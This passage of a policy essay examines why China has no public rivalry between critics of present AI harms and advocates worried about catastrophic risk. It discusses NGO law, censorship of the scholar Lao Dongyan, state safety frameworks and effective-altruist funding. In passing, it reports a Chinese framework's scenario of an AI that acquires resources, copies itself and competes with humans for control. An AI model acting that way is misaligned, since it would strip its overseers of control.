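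Some founders avoid the system by registering a company, attaching themselves to a legal organisation or not registering at all. The last option is risky. In 2025 the authorities banned 203 illegal organisations, and another 660 dissolved voluntarily or after officials persuaded them to, as Li Yumei (2026) reports in *打击冒用“全国”等字样命名 去年共取缔各类非法社会组织203个*. These figures are poor evidence of a campaign against critics, because the ministry mainly targeted groups that used words like "China" or "national" to fake official backing, and the ones it named include a steel traders' alliance and a committee of master chefs.

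Control also varies widely by field. ICNL finds that groups providing social services face fewer restrictions, while officials watch labour, legal aid and advocacy groups closely. Civil society groups pushed for the domestic violence law that took effect in 2016. Since 2015, environmental groups registered at city level or above have been able to bring public interest lawsuits. So a group that taught pensioners to recognise AI-generated scam calls might well find a sponsor, while one that campaigned against police use of facial recognition almost certainly would not.

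### Foreign groups and foreign money

A separate law has governed foreign non-profits since January 2017, and it puts the police in charge of them. *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes two ways for them to work legally. To open a representative office, a foreign group must have operated abroad for at least two years, find a supervisory unit in an official directory of permitted fields, and then register with the provincial police. It can instead run a temporary activity of up to a year with a Chinese partner, such as a public institution or a registered non-profit. The partner must file the plans at least 15 days ahead.

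The law bars foreign groups from carrying out or funding political activities, and from raising donations in mainland China. It also forbids Chinese organisations and individuals to take money from a foreign group that has neither registered an office nor filed an activity. An American foundation would therefore have to do one or the other before it could fund a few researchers in Chengdu who study discrimination by hiring software, and officials would have to agree that the work wasn't political.

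The number of foreign NGO offices has still grown. There were 305 at the end of 2017 and 524 two years later, according to Li Lei (2020) in *Registered overseas NGOs increase on mainland*. Batke, an editor at the online magazine ChinaFile, counted 608 in June 2022, and Morgan Lewis gives 728 for March 2026. The 62 new offices in 2025 were the most in five years.

Many of these offices have little to do with campaigning. Trade was their most common field in ChinaFile's count from the law's first months. Conventus Law mentions more recent arrivals, including two accountancy bodies and the American Heart Association. Morgan Lewis doesn't break down the 728 by field, so we can't tell from the total whether any of them works on the harms of AI.

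The number of refused registrations is a poor measure of how much China's law on foreign NGOs restricts them. In May 2019 ChinaFile knew of no foreign group that the police had explicitly refused to register. But a group has to find a sponsor, called a supervisory unit, before it can apply, and Morgan Lewis reports that potential sponsors hesitate because their duties are vague and they fear liability. Groups that can't find a sponsor don't get as far as the police, so they aren't counted as refusals.

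Shanghai has made it easier for some foreign groups to find a supervisory unit. Since January 2026, the authorities in its Lin-gang Special Area have been able to fill that role for groups working in economics and technology. The area also offers subsidies and easier access to the foreign internet. This could help a foreign institute that studies the technical reliability of AI more than one that defends migrant workers against the software that manages them.

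### Unions and lawyers

In the United States, a worker with a complaint about AI can take it to a union. In China, the Communist Party leads the only legal union federation, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) points out that unions have been among the most vocal critics of AI in the West.

Delivery riders are the clearest example of workers with a grievance but no independent union to take it up. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu caused public outrage with an exposé of the algorithms that push riders to drive dangerously. In another country, a riders' union might have campaigned on that article for years. Independent labour groups once did some of this work in China, but the authorities have harassed many labour, legal aid and advocacy groups or forced them to close, ICNL reports.

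The government has also punished lawyers who might take such cases. In August 2016 it tried four legal activists in what ChinaFile's *The Future of China's Legal System* (2016) calls show trials. Wang Yu, a lawyer who represented rights advocates and Uighur academics, went to prison, and in 2022 found that a pandemic health app on her phone restricted where she could travel, according to the Taipei Times (2022). Although these prosecutions weren't about AI, they left fewer lawyers willing to turn one client's grievance into a public cause, which is how many American complaints about technology become well known.

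### Yaqiu Wang's argument

The human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang gives the fullest statement of this explanation in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026).

1. People in China do have complaints about AI. They write online about fraud, bad products and lost jobs.
2. In the United States, digital rights groups, unions, environmentalists, parents and lawyers turn such complaints into pressure on companies and governments.
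3. Since Xi Jinping took power in 2012, the Chinese government has crushed the independent organisations that could do the same, imprisoned rights lawyers and silenced labour activists.
4. Censors remove criticism that crosses political lines, and surveillance makes it easier for the state to spot people who try to organise.
5. So the quiet in China is a product of control, and nobody should mistake it for consent.

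The claims about organisations are well supported, and the conclusion is sound if we read it narrowly, as saying that when people can't organise, we can't tell from their silence whether they are content. Wang cites a survey in which far more people in China than in America thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. She is reasonably suspicious of the result because of censorship, but her doubts about the survey aren't evidence for the opposite view.

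Some of Wang's examples also don't support the argument well. Wang describes three kinds of censored article. In two of them, writers wanted more access to AI, either urging the government to allow foreign AI tools or worrying that China was becoming an "AI island". Only the third, on how AI will lower the quality of creative work, resembles harms criticism. Wang also describes police in Shanghai questioning a man who wore a surveillance camera costume at Halloween in 2023. But the police were breaking up crowds in which people mocked several state policies, so the incident is better evidence about how the state treats street gatherings than about how it treats criticism of AI.

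Wang writes about resistance to AI in general and doesn't address why people who worry about discrimination and people who worry about extinction don't criticise each other. If the government allowed independent digital rights groups, they would probably target the police and the big platforms first, and might never criticise the scientists who warn about superintelligence.

### The case of Lao Dongyan

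Wang's main example of how an individual can suffer for criticism is the Tsinghua law professor Lao Dongyan. On 31 October 2019, Lao published a long essay on WeChat opposing facial recognition in the Beijing subway. The Centre for China Analysis and Strategy, an Indian think tank, quotes her warning that any data in the hands of companies is also in the hands of the government.

A few months later Lao fought the same technology at home. In March 2020 posters in her building's lifts told residents to download an app and submit their faces for a new entry system. TechNode's *Face recognition is creeping Chinese netizens out* (2020), drawing on a profile in Renwu, describes how she responded. She posted her research in residents' chat groups, one with nearly 500 members, and sent the property managers and the neighbourhood committee a legal opinion arguing that the scheme broke the law. Officials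 invited her to a meeting, where they seemed mostly worried about their own legal risk. When she asked who would keep the data, they suggested the property company, a local government office or the police, and she remained concerned. They eventually let residents who objected use a key card, an ID registration or a phone app instead.

She later criticised systems run by the state, with worse results. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese censors delete post hitting out at mass, high-tech pandemic surveillance* reported that censors deleted a post about mass pandemic surveillance in May 2022, and that she wrote about the subject again two days later. She had more than 400,000 followers on Weibo, a social media platform similar to X, but that September, a month before a Party congress, they found her account empty. Chen, in *Another China policy critic vanishes from social media ahead of party congress*,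 could not establish who had cleared the account, and Lao declined to comment.

The best-documented episode began on 26 July 2024, when the police ministry and the internet regulator proposed a national internet ID. Users would prove their identity once, to the government, and then use the ID to log in to many apps. Lao compared this to putting a surveillance device on everything a person does online. Biometric Update's *China censors online criticism of digital ID plan* reports that pro-government users attacked her, the post disappeared, and Weibo muted her 800,000-follower account for 90 days. Yaqiu Wang (2024) reported in *Former aid to New York governor arrested, Released journalist detained again* that state media also attacked Lao, that Weibo acted against her Tsinghua colleague Huang Yusheng as well, and that censors removed more than eight critical articles.

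On 27 August 2024 officials stressed that people could go online without the ID. This was a small concession at most, because the proposal had presented the ID as voluntary from the start. The official consultation drew over 17,000 comments, according to the China Media Project, but the final rules of May 2025 were much like the draft. *China tightens internet controls with new centralised form of virtual ID* (Liu, 2025) found that almost nobody was criticising them online by then. The organised criticism came from abroad. For example, CHRD and ARTICLE 19's *China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025) warned that the scheme would hinder human rights defenders.

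Lao lost posts and, for a time, her audience, but Liu still described her as a Tsinghua professor in 2025. Her colleague Xu Zhangrun fared much worse. Tsinghua banned him from teaching in March 2019 and investigated him after he wrote essays criticising Party policy and Xi Jinping, according to ChinaFile's *What Does the Punishment of a Prominent Scholar Mean for Intellectual Freedom* (2019). Lao had signed a letter supporting him.

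In 2020 Lao won a compromise from a property manager, but in 2024 she was suspended for criticising the police ministry. This suggests that the target of criticism matters more than the technology involved. However, her audience had also grown from a few hundred neighbours to 800,000 strangers, which may have worried censors as much as her target did.

Lao also faces hostility from the public. In late 2025, social media users attacked her and another law professor, Zhao Hong, for supporting a rule that seals the records of minor offences, including drug use. NPC Observer (2025) notes that some users accused academics of having too much influence over the law, and that censors took down a trending topic about Zhao. The dispute was not about AI, but it shows how exposed a scholar is without an organisation to take some of the abuse.

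Lao's opponents in these accounts are officials, property managers and angry internet users, not AI risk advocates. Her punishments would give a colleague good reason to avoid criticising the police, but no obvious reason to avoid calling superintelligence a distraction.

### One complaint in two countries

If a teenager in the United States becomes dependent on a chatbot and comes to serious harm, the parents can sue. Wang notes that several families have done so, alleging that chatbots contributed to their children's suicides. Child safety groups can then cite the case to demand new rules, and reporters can call those groups for later stories. State officials can also sue. In June 2026 the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin *人工智能月刊* listed a lawsuit by Florida's attorney general against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Even if the first family settles, others can keep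 pressing the complaint.

Chinese parents can complain to the company, post online or go to court. Chinese courts hear claims against AI companies, and the January 2026 issue of the same bulletin lists the country's first lawsuit over harm from an AI "hallucination", a confident false answer. But judges may be lenient towards developers. In March 2026 the president of the Supreme People's Court told the legislature that courts had recognised a "margin for error" in innovation (Dang, 2026, *China’s top court says it treats AI cases with care*).

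The parents would run into trouble after that, if they tried to turn their complaint into a public campaign. To register a group with other families, they would need a supervisory unit to sponsor it, and an unregistered group would struggle to raise money. A lawyer who made the case a public cause would risk the punishment that others have faced for doing so. The complaint therefore goes no further unless officials decide to take it up.

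The Chinese government sometimes acts quickly on AI harms. It has already ordered AI companies to keep users from becoming dependent on their AI companions, so a Chinese teenager might get protection sooner than an American one. But the teenager's parents would have little say in what the rule covers or what happens if it fails.

A real case followed much the same path. In October 2019 a safari park in Hangzhou told Guo Bing, a law professor with a ticket, that visitors now had to use facial recognition. He refused, and sued when the park would neither admit him nor refund him. In November 2020 a court awarded him 1,038 yuan (about $160) and ordered the park to delete his data. The court rejected his broader claim that the park's use of face and fingerprint recognition was unlawful, and he appealed. Social media users overwhelmingly supported him.

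Guo had no organisation that could bring more cases, but governments in China continued to restrict facial recognition. TechNode reports that Nanjing ordered property sales offices to remove their facial recognition systems, and that Tianjin banned companies and public institutions from collecting faces and fingerprints. Gong and Luo report in *What You Need to Know When Using Facial Recognition Technology in China?* that China issued national rules on the technology in March 2025. It's hard to know how much of this Guo caused, because Hangzhou had drafted limits on property managers a month before the judgment. None of the local measures that TechNode lists restricts the police.

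### Criticism that officials tolerate

The party-state tolerates a good deal of criticism of AI harms and publishes some of it. In November 2020 the Party journal Banyuetan called for limits on facial recognition, and the national broadcaster aired three programmes on the protection of personal information. In July 2026 the overseas edition of the People's Daily carried *如果AI代替我们来思考*, in which Wang Meihua worries that students who let AI write for them will lose the ability to think for themselves. Wang's own essay on the missing resistance concedes that people can discuss scams and job losses, and cites a widely discussed court ruling that it was unlawful for a company to fire a worker because AI had taken over the job.

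This tolerance is patchy. Censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, the New York Times reports, and state outlets have compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to those of the Luddites. A feminist group drew attention to tutorials for making sexually explicit deepfakes, but its attempts to report the images failed. Small groups that care about AI harms do exist and can speak, but they lack a way to make a platform or a ministry respond.

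Limits on independent organisations don't fully explain why China lacks this rivalry. Officials often accept criticism of companies, and Liu Yanhong's 2019 attack on fellow lawyers showed that a scholar can also dismiss talk of catastrophe in print.

The limits may still have affected what happened after Liu's article. Without organisations like DAIR to continue the argument, a scholar's complaint is usually dropped after it is published. This could explain why the lawyers' dispute stayed in the law journals, but not why so few scholars in other fields have started one.

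### Do the limits weigh equally on risk advocates?

On paper, limits on independent organisations do explain the lack of a public rivalry. A group devoted to preventing extinction and a group devoted to delivery riders both need a supervisory unit. The rules on foreign money may hurt the extinction group more, because much of the funding for its work comes from abroad. According to ICNL, registered Chinese non-profits must also report their international contacts and seek approval for foreign donations.

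In practice, risk advocates can do more than harms critics without an organisation of their own. A harms critic usually needs victims who will speak, a lawyer and some way to reach the public. A scientist who fears losing control of AI can write papers, advise officials and attend conferences from a university post. In April 2026 the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in London for the fifth in a series of dialogues on AI risk. They signed a statement calling on countries to work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of biology (Tsinghua AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). Two organisations based outside China arranged the meeting, so the Chinese scientists didn't have to register one of their own to take part.

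University ethicists have similar freedom when they write about distant dangers. In July 2026 Yang Qingfeng and colleagues published a report on the risks of superintelligence through Fudan University's think tank. People who want an organisation can also get round registration, for example by forming a company, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, works on AI safety.

Risk advocates' message is also easier for officials to accept. Xi Jinping has warned against letting AI "spiral out of control", so a scientist who says the same is agreeing with the leadership.

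But only some risk advocates have this advantage. A Chinese group that campaigned publicly for a pause like the one the Future of Life Institute wanted would be opposing the national plan to lead the world in AI, and would probably have as much trouble finding a supervisory unit as a Chinese DAIR would. The limits therefore restrict harms critics most, but they also favour risk advocates who advise officials over those who campaign. Scientists who rely on private access to officials have little reason to fight with anyone in public.

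## Does the state's control of the agenda explain it?

Chinese scientists who advise officials in private still work within an agenda they didn't set. The party-state decides which dangers of AI count as problems, which ministry handles them, and when. American harms critics and risk advocates each worry that the other will win politicians' attention first. On this explanation, their Chinese counterparts have no reason to compete this way because the leadership already has both kinds of danger on its agenda, takes advice through committees rather than public campaigns, and censors criticism that contradicts its goals.

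Experts and the public have sometimes changed topics when the leadership did, as we would expect if its agenda matters this much. But Chinese experts spoke up about the loss of human control before the leadership did.

### Both dangers on one list

In September 2021 an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence. The six basic requirements include protecting privacy and promoting fairness, which includes helping vulnerable groups. Another is that AI always remain under human control, with people able to shut a system down at any time. A separate provision calls on developers to avoid bias in their data and algorithms. An American harms critic could endorse most of these norms, and a risk advocate could endorse the requirement for human control.

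The 2024 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework put the two concerns even closer together, listing worse discrimination and a future loss of control under one heading, ethical risks. The passage on control has since become more alarming. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in 2024 the drafters wrote that they could not rule out an AI that obtained resources on its own, copied itself and competed with humans for control. A year later they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, and an expert commentary on the internet regulator's website described a threat to human survival.

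The latest version is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The framework sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in use, and secondary effects on society. One of its five governing principles is "preventing loss of control". The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that its speed and direction may exceed what people can foresee or manage. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview with the state broadcaster, the law scholar Wen Yuheng explained that the second version added jobs and ethics to the secondary effects, while the third pays more attention to AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

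In a speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping spoke about human control in almost the same words the expert committee had used in 2021. Two days later, the state news agency Xinhua published a commentary on the speech, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), that covered biased algorithms, invasions of privacy and loss of control together.

A researcher who studies hiring discrimination and one who studies runaway AI can therefore both show that the government officially recognizes their subject, and neither has to displace the other's. But this can't be enough to prevent a rivalry, because President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also covered both kinds of danger, from discrimination in housing to models that might evade human control, and the American camps kept arguing. It is easy to add a subject to a list, but research money and inspectors' time are scarce, and the framework doesn't allocate either.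 It isn't binding, although Wen expects regulators to judge companies against it during inspections.

A shared list may do more to prevent a quarrel in China because outsiders can't campaign to have it rewritten and can influence it only by taking part in the drafting.

### How experts change a rule

In a 2023 paper, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment compares that drafting to a funnel with four layers. Real-world events raise a problem, and Party ideology shapes how officials see it. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies then propose ways to deal with it, and the ministries write the rules. Ideas can move back and forth between the layers.

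China's rules on generative AI show how much experts can change in a few months. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, trace how the rules were revised after the Cyberspace Administration of China released a draft in April 2023. The draft required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and output, which was practically impossible. Scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing changes to specific provisions, while Baidu and other companies quietly lobbied for similar changes. The final version in July adopted many of these suggestions. Standards bodies, especially TC260, then wrote technical documents that made it clearer to developers how to comply.

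Some of this happened in public, with the scholars criticising a powerful regulator's text. But they were asking for better wording, not trying to embarrass the regulator or defeat another group of experts.

The people who explain official documents to the public are often close to those who wrote them. According to 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice from the regulator's WeChat account, TC260 drafted the third framework with research institutes and companies, under the regulator's guidance. The notice names two of the institutions involved, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the regulator's data and technology centre. Two of the three experts in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) work for those institutions. One of the two experts, Wang Zhiwei, pointed out weaknesses, including a lack of routine testing for contaminated training data and for backdoors in open-source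 components, but presented them as work still to do.

A specialist who helps draft national standards can get a concern into the next version by persuading a few colleagues. Attacking one of them in a newspaper would probably make that harder. This seems a good explanation for their restraint, but most Chinese scholars who write about AI don't draft national standards.

Ordinary people's complaints sometimes reach the drafters too. The rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 require platforms to protect the pay and rest of workers dispatched by software. Renwu had published its exposé on delivery riders only 18 months earlier, which suggests that the article helped bring about this requirement.

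Committees might also hide a feud instead of preventing one. If a specialist in discrimination and one in loss of control fought over a paragraph of the framework, the public would see only the finished paragraph. We can't tell from TC260's list of institutions whether the drafting was friendly.

### What censors remove

In most known cases of censorship about AI, the writer had criticised something the state runs or promotes, such as the internet ID or self-driving cars. It is less obvious which state goal was at stake in the article on AI and creative work.

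None of these cases involved a harms critic attacking a risk advocate, or the reverse. We only know about deletions that somebody noticed and recorded, so there may have been others. Still, the pattern suggests that censors protect the state's projects rather than harmony among people who worry about AI.

State media have even given harms critics some political cover to attack risk advocates. Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering" in September 2026, after American AI companies and their researchers had again warned of catastrophe. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors had used the same word about the pause letter. Global Times, a state newspaper, called Anthropic's proposal to slow AI development a "Cold War" tactic. A Chinese scholar could have argued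 that such warnings draw attention away from exploited riders and defrauded pensioners while agreeing with the state press about the Americans.

Since Xi says that AI must remain under human control, ridiculing a Chinese scientist for saying so would be riskier than dismissing the American warnings. But fear of the censors does not explain why so few harms critics make the safer argument.

### From the 2017 plan to "AI+"

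Official priorities have changed several times since 2017, so we can check whether the discussion changed with them. In 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the work, local governments competed to attract companies, and officials imposed few rules. Singer and Sheehan report that China's share of worldwide equity investment in AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017.

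By 2020 the leadership was more confident in China's technology and more worried about the power of the companies that owned it. Regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi. The Cyberspace Administration became the most powerful AI regulator. It wrote the rules on recommendation algorithms, and the rules on deepfakes that took effect in January 2023. Singer and Sheehan see control over information as the main purpose of both. Platforms had to let users turn off personalised recommendations, but they also had to spread "positive energy", a requirement too vague to enforce.

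ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the Chinese economy was struggling. Growth was about 3% that year, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% the following June. American limits on chip exports also seemed to threaten China's AI industry. The leadership now wanted growth more than control, which is part of why the experts and companies who objected to the generative AI draft were so successful. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, was the second of seven bodies to sign the final version. Officials also put off a comprehensive AI law.

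Safety then rose on the agenda while the drive for growth continued. In July 2024 a meeting of the Party's Central Committee called for China to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". In 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI could bring unprecedented risks. That August the State Council issued its "AI+" policy, which set a target of more than 70% adoption of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) lists the policy's six areas as science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

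Officials in a ministry or province with an adoption target have good reason to dislike anyone who wants AI to spread more slowly, whether that person fears lost jobs or human extinction. The policy gives officials no obvious reason to prefer one objection to the other.

### Did the discussion follow?

Some of the writing on AI clearly followed the state's agenda. Criminal lawyers rushed to write about AI after the 2017 plan, as Liu Yanhong complained. The state-linked China Academy of Information and Communications Technology opened its January 2026 report on governing AI safety, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, with the "AI+" policy, and argued that development would last only with a "safety core" built into it. Zhang Hongshi (2026), who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, begins *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* with two quotations from Xi's July speech. Zhang then lists false answers, misuse of data and deepfakes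 alongside loss of control, and proposes the monitoring, warning and emergency systems that Xi had called for. The essay appeared in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper. An official expert writing there would be expected to follow the Party line, so the essay isn't good evidence about what most scholars do.

Academic work on AI ethics followed the state's agenda less closely. Most of the articles in Zhu's review date from 2020, when officials were turning to the control of information, yet security was not among the articles' main subjects. The state had already called for work on ethics in its 2017 plan, so it may well have encouraged the field to grow, but it doesn't seem to have dictated which problems scholars found interesting.

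Legal scholars also kept arguing for an AI law while the government put it off. By 2024 they had produced at least two competing drafts. In the introduction to *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a symposium in a university journal (Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues, 2024), the editor called faster legislation the mainstream view among scholars, but found much disagreement about the law's goals, structure and rules. Officials have since become more interested. In August 2026, a senior diplomat told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research on broader AI legislation.

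The discussion of catastrophic risk is the hardest thing for this explanation to account for. Singer and Sheehan write that before late 2022, "AI safety" in China mostly meant control over content. Senior academics with close ties to the government then began to argue for work on catastrophic risks, including loss of control, while the leadership was mainly concerned with growth. They began before the Party's statement of July 2024, and for months after it there was still no clear sign of a government-backed safety institute.

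These experts may have persuaded the leadership, known which way official thinking was moving, or learned from foreign colleagues and ChatGPT at the same time as officials did. In any of these cases, they had room to speak before the leadership had settled on a view, much as Elmgren describes. If any of them had thought present harms mattered more, they could have said that too.

Singer and Sheehan think AI companies that once largely chose their own policies on catastrophic risk may now be more reluctant to depart from what the Party seems to want. After the start-up DeepSeek released a model in early 2025 that was close to the best American ones, the authorities began to watch the company more closely, and some of its staff reportedly gave up their passports.

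We know much less about the public. People can evidently read about a subject before officials raise it, since the Western essays on advanced AI circulate freely. The public was sometimes ahead of the state on present harms, as when people were angry about delivery algorithms and facial recognition before there were national rules on either. To see whether people turned from one kind of danger to the other when the leadership did, we would need yearly counts of posts about each, and nobody seems to have made them.

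### The minister's six risks

In September 2026 two parts of the party-state listed the dangers of AI. 钛媒体's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that Wang Lihong, an official at the Cyberspace Administration, named five at a press conference on 1 September. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, whose ministry catches spies, named six in an essay for the Cyberspace Administration's magazine. *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), on the Chinese finance site JRJ, reproduces his explanation of each.

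| Place | Wang Lihong, Cyberspace Administration | Chen Yixin, Ministry of State Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical weaknesses that are hard to remove | Threats to political security |
| 2 | Leaps in capability, with extreme loss of control | Faster and more automated cyberattacks |
| 3 | Risks that change as new applications appear | Espionage and leaks of secrets |
| 4 | Misuse that harms social order and ethics | Foreign monopolies on technology |
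| 5 | Technological hegemony | Disruption of social governance, including bias and misuse of personal data |
| 6 | | Changes in warfare |

Chen is most specific about foreign enemies. On political security, he warns that hostile forces can cheaply mass-produce deepfakes and rumours, in a country where more than 500 million people use AI products. Thorbecke describes this as a fear for social stability, but Chen's own wording is more political. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes him warning of a direct threat to "political, institutional and ideological security".

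In his passage on cyberattacks, he names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Under espionage, he worries about foreign agencies that collect Chinese citizens' private data, and about Chinese users who give sensitive information to foreign AI products. On monopolies, he complains that some countries use national security as an excuse to keep advanced technology from others. On warfare, he discusses how AI helped to choose targets in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

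The fifth of Chen's six categories covers many of the American harms critics' subjects. Chen writes that opaque algorithms and corrupted data may amplify existing prejudice, that companies may lose their users' trust if personal information is misused, and that automated decisions make it hard to establish who is responsible. He treats these mainly as problems for those who govern society, and says little about the people who lose a job or a loan. He doesn't mention surveillance by the Chinese state in any of the six categories.

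A risk advocate would find even less in the essay. Loss of human control is not one of the six categories, and Thorbecke notes that the essay never mentions human extinction. Chen's remedies include closer coordination between departments, tougher security reviews, a platform for monitoring AI risks and faster legislation. He also wants more research on Chinese chips and software. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) shows that Beijing was not proposing to slow AI down.

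We shouldn't read too much into the order, because neither official described the list as a ranking. But it seems significant that the Cyberspace Administration included extreme loss of control while the Ministry of State Security left it out. Each official seems to have focused on the dangers that their own institution handles. Singer and Sheehan describe fierce competition between Chinese ministries, in which the order of signatures on a major regulation can affect budgets and careers. So the state's agenda is less uniform than this explanation suggests, and an expert who disagrees with one ministry's priorities may find another ministry that shares the expert's view.

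Scholars can also dispute the priorities in print. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng Chunlu (2025) complains that existing research treats AI as an ordinary social risk and neglects its effects on the future. This is close to the American risk advocates' complaint about their critics, and it comes from a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Weng wants China to plan for an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl nuclear accident by setting safety thresholds, preparing for the worst case and building backup systems. The plan also addresses present harms, calling for more transparent algorithms and for limits on the energy use and "ethical debts" that AI could pass on to later generations.

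A harms critic could answer Weng in the same kind of journal by arguing that an imaginary Chernobyl matters less than the riders and borrowers whom software already harms. Both authors could cite the official lists in support. The state's control of the agenda helps to explain why nobody in China campaigns to remove either danger from those lists, but it does much less to discourage scholars from arguing about which should come first.

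## Does the absence of effective-altruist money explain it?

American scholars who argue about which danger of AI should come first are often also arguing about money. Donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, have paid for much of the work on catastrophic AI risk in the United States and Britain. No donor is known to have done the same in China. According to this explanation, Chinese risk advocates lacked the money to become a separate camp, and harms critics had no wealthy rival to resent.

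### What the money built

The main donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Few people worked on the subject then, so it paid mostly for training and new research centres.

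In 2019, for example, it gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students linked to Stanford were still running as a side project. The first cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), takes around 100 people at a time and runs several cohorts a year. It reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security, some of them at the biggest AI companies and in government institutes.

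The donor also funded training for government work. It spent $2,869,940 on the 2022 cohort of a fellowship that placed people in full-time jobs on AI or biosecurity policy, according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, it was also the first funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which sends fellows to Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks for a year or two.

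These sums now look small. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The total for 2026 should pass $1 billion. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is due to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three.

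More than money held the field together. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how members also spread their ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Some of the best-known career advice comes from 80,000 Hours, a British charity that helps people choose careers that will do the most good.

### Why harms critics resent it

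The simplest complaint is that a dollar spent on preventing extinction can't also be spent on fighting discrimination. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Bristow and colleagues report that many researchers who worked on algorithmic harms had struggled to find funding, and saw AI risk advocates recruit students, get sympathetic people into influential positions and shape how governments responded to AI. Horizon's placements in Congress make it easy to see why they felt this way. Some risk advocates deny any imbalance.

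Critics also object to where the money comes from. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, in a paper summarised in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, trace the ambition to build superhuman AI to a group of ideologies that includes effective altruism, and trace those ideologies to eugenics. They argue that supporters of this ambition use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. Bo and colleagues note other scholars' complaints that the field's ties to effective altruism make its members think alike and exclude outsiders.

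Gebru and Torres count tens of billions of dollars from current and former billionaires, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. This is far more than anyone has given to AI safety. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments for 2024 through 2026 total about $1.5 billion, and the billionaires include people like Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen, who build AI or invest in it for profit. But funding for AI development and AI safety overlaps. Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI, so critics have some reason to say that the same donors paid both to build the technology and to warn about it.

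Harms critics have rich supporters too. In October 2025, ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, pledged $500 million over five years to an initiative called Humanity AI, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $100 million a year, which also has to cover education and the arts. In May 2026, the initiative's pooled fund gave $500,000 each to DAIR, the AI Now Institute and eight other organisations, and $3 million to a project that Data & Society leads, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists another $2 million for AI Now among MacArthur's own grants.

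So harms critics are right that there is an imbalance, at least today. Resolution's grant is 320 times as large as DAIR's, and Coefficient Giving expects to commit about ten times as much to AI in 2026 as the ten foundations have pledged per year on average. The foundations may spend more on AI outside this initiative, but probably not enough to close the gap.

But most of this money arrived after the feud had begun. Coefficient Giving spent only $46 million on technical AI safety research in 2024, a year after the pause letter and the reply to it. The Future of Life Institute had a different major donor, the Musk Foundation. A feud evidently needs far less than a billion dollars a year, just enough for a few people on each side to do this work full-time. It is also more likely if one side thinks the other has too much money.

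### A cautious start in China

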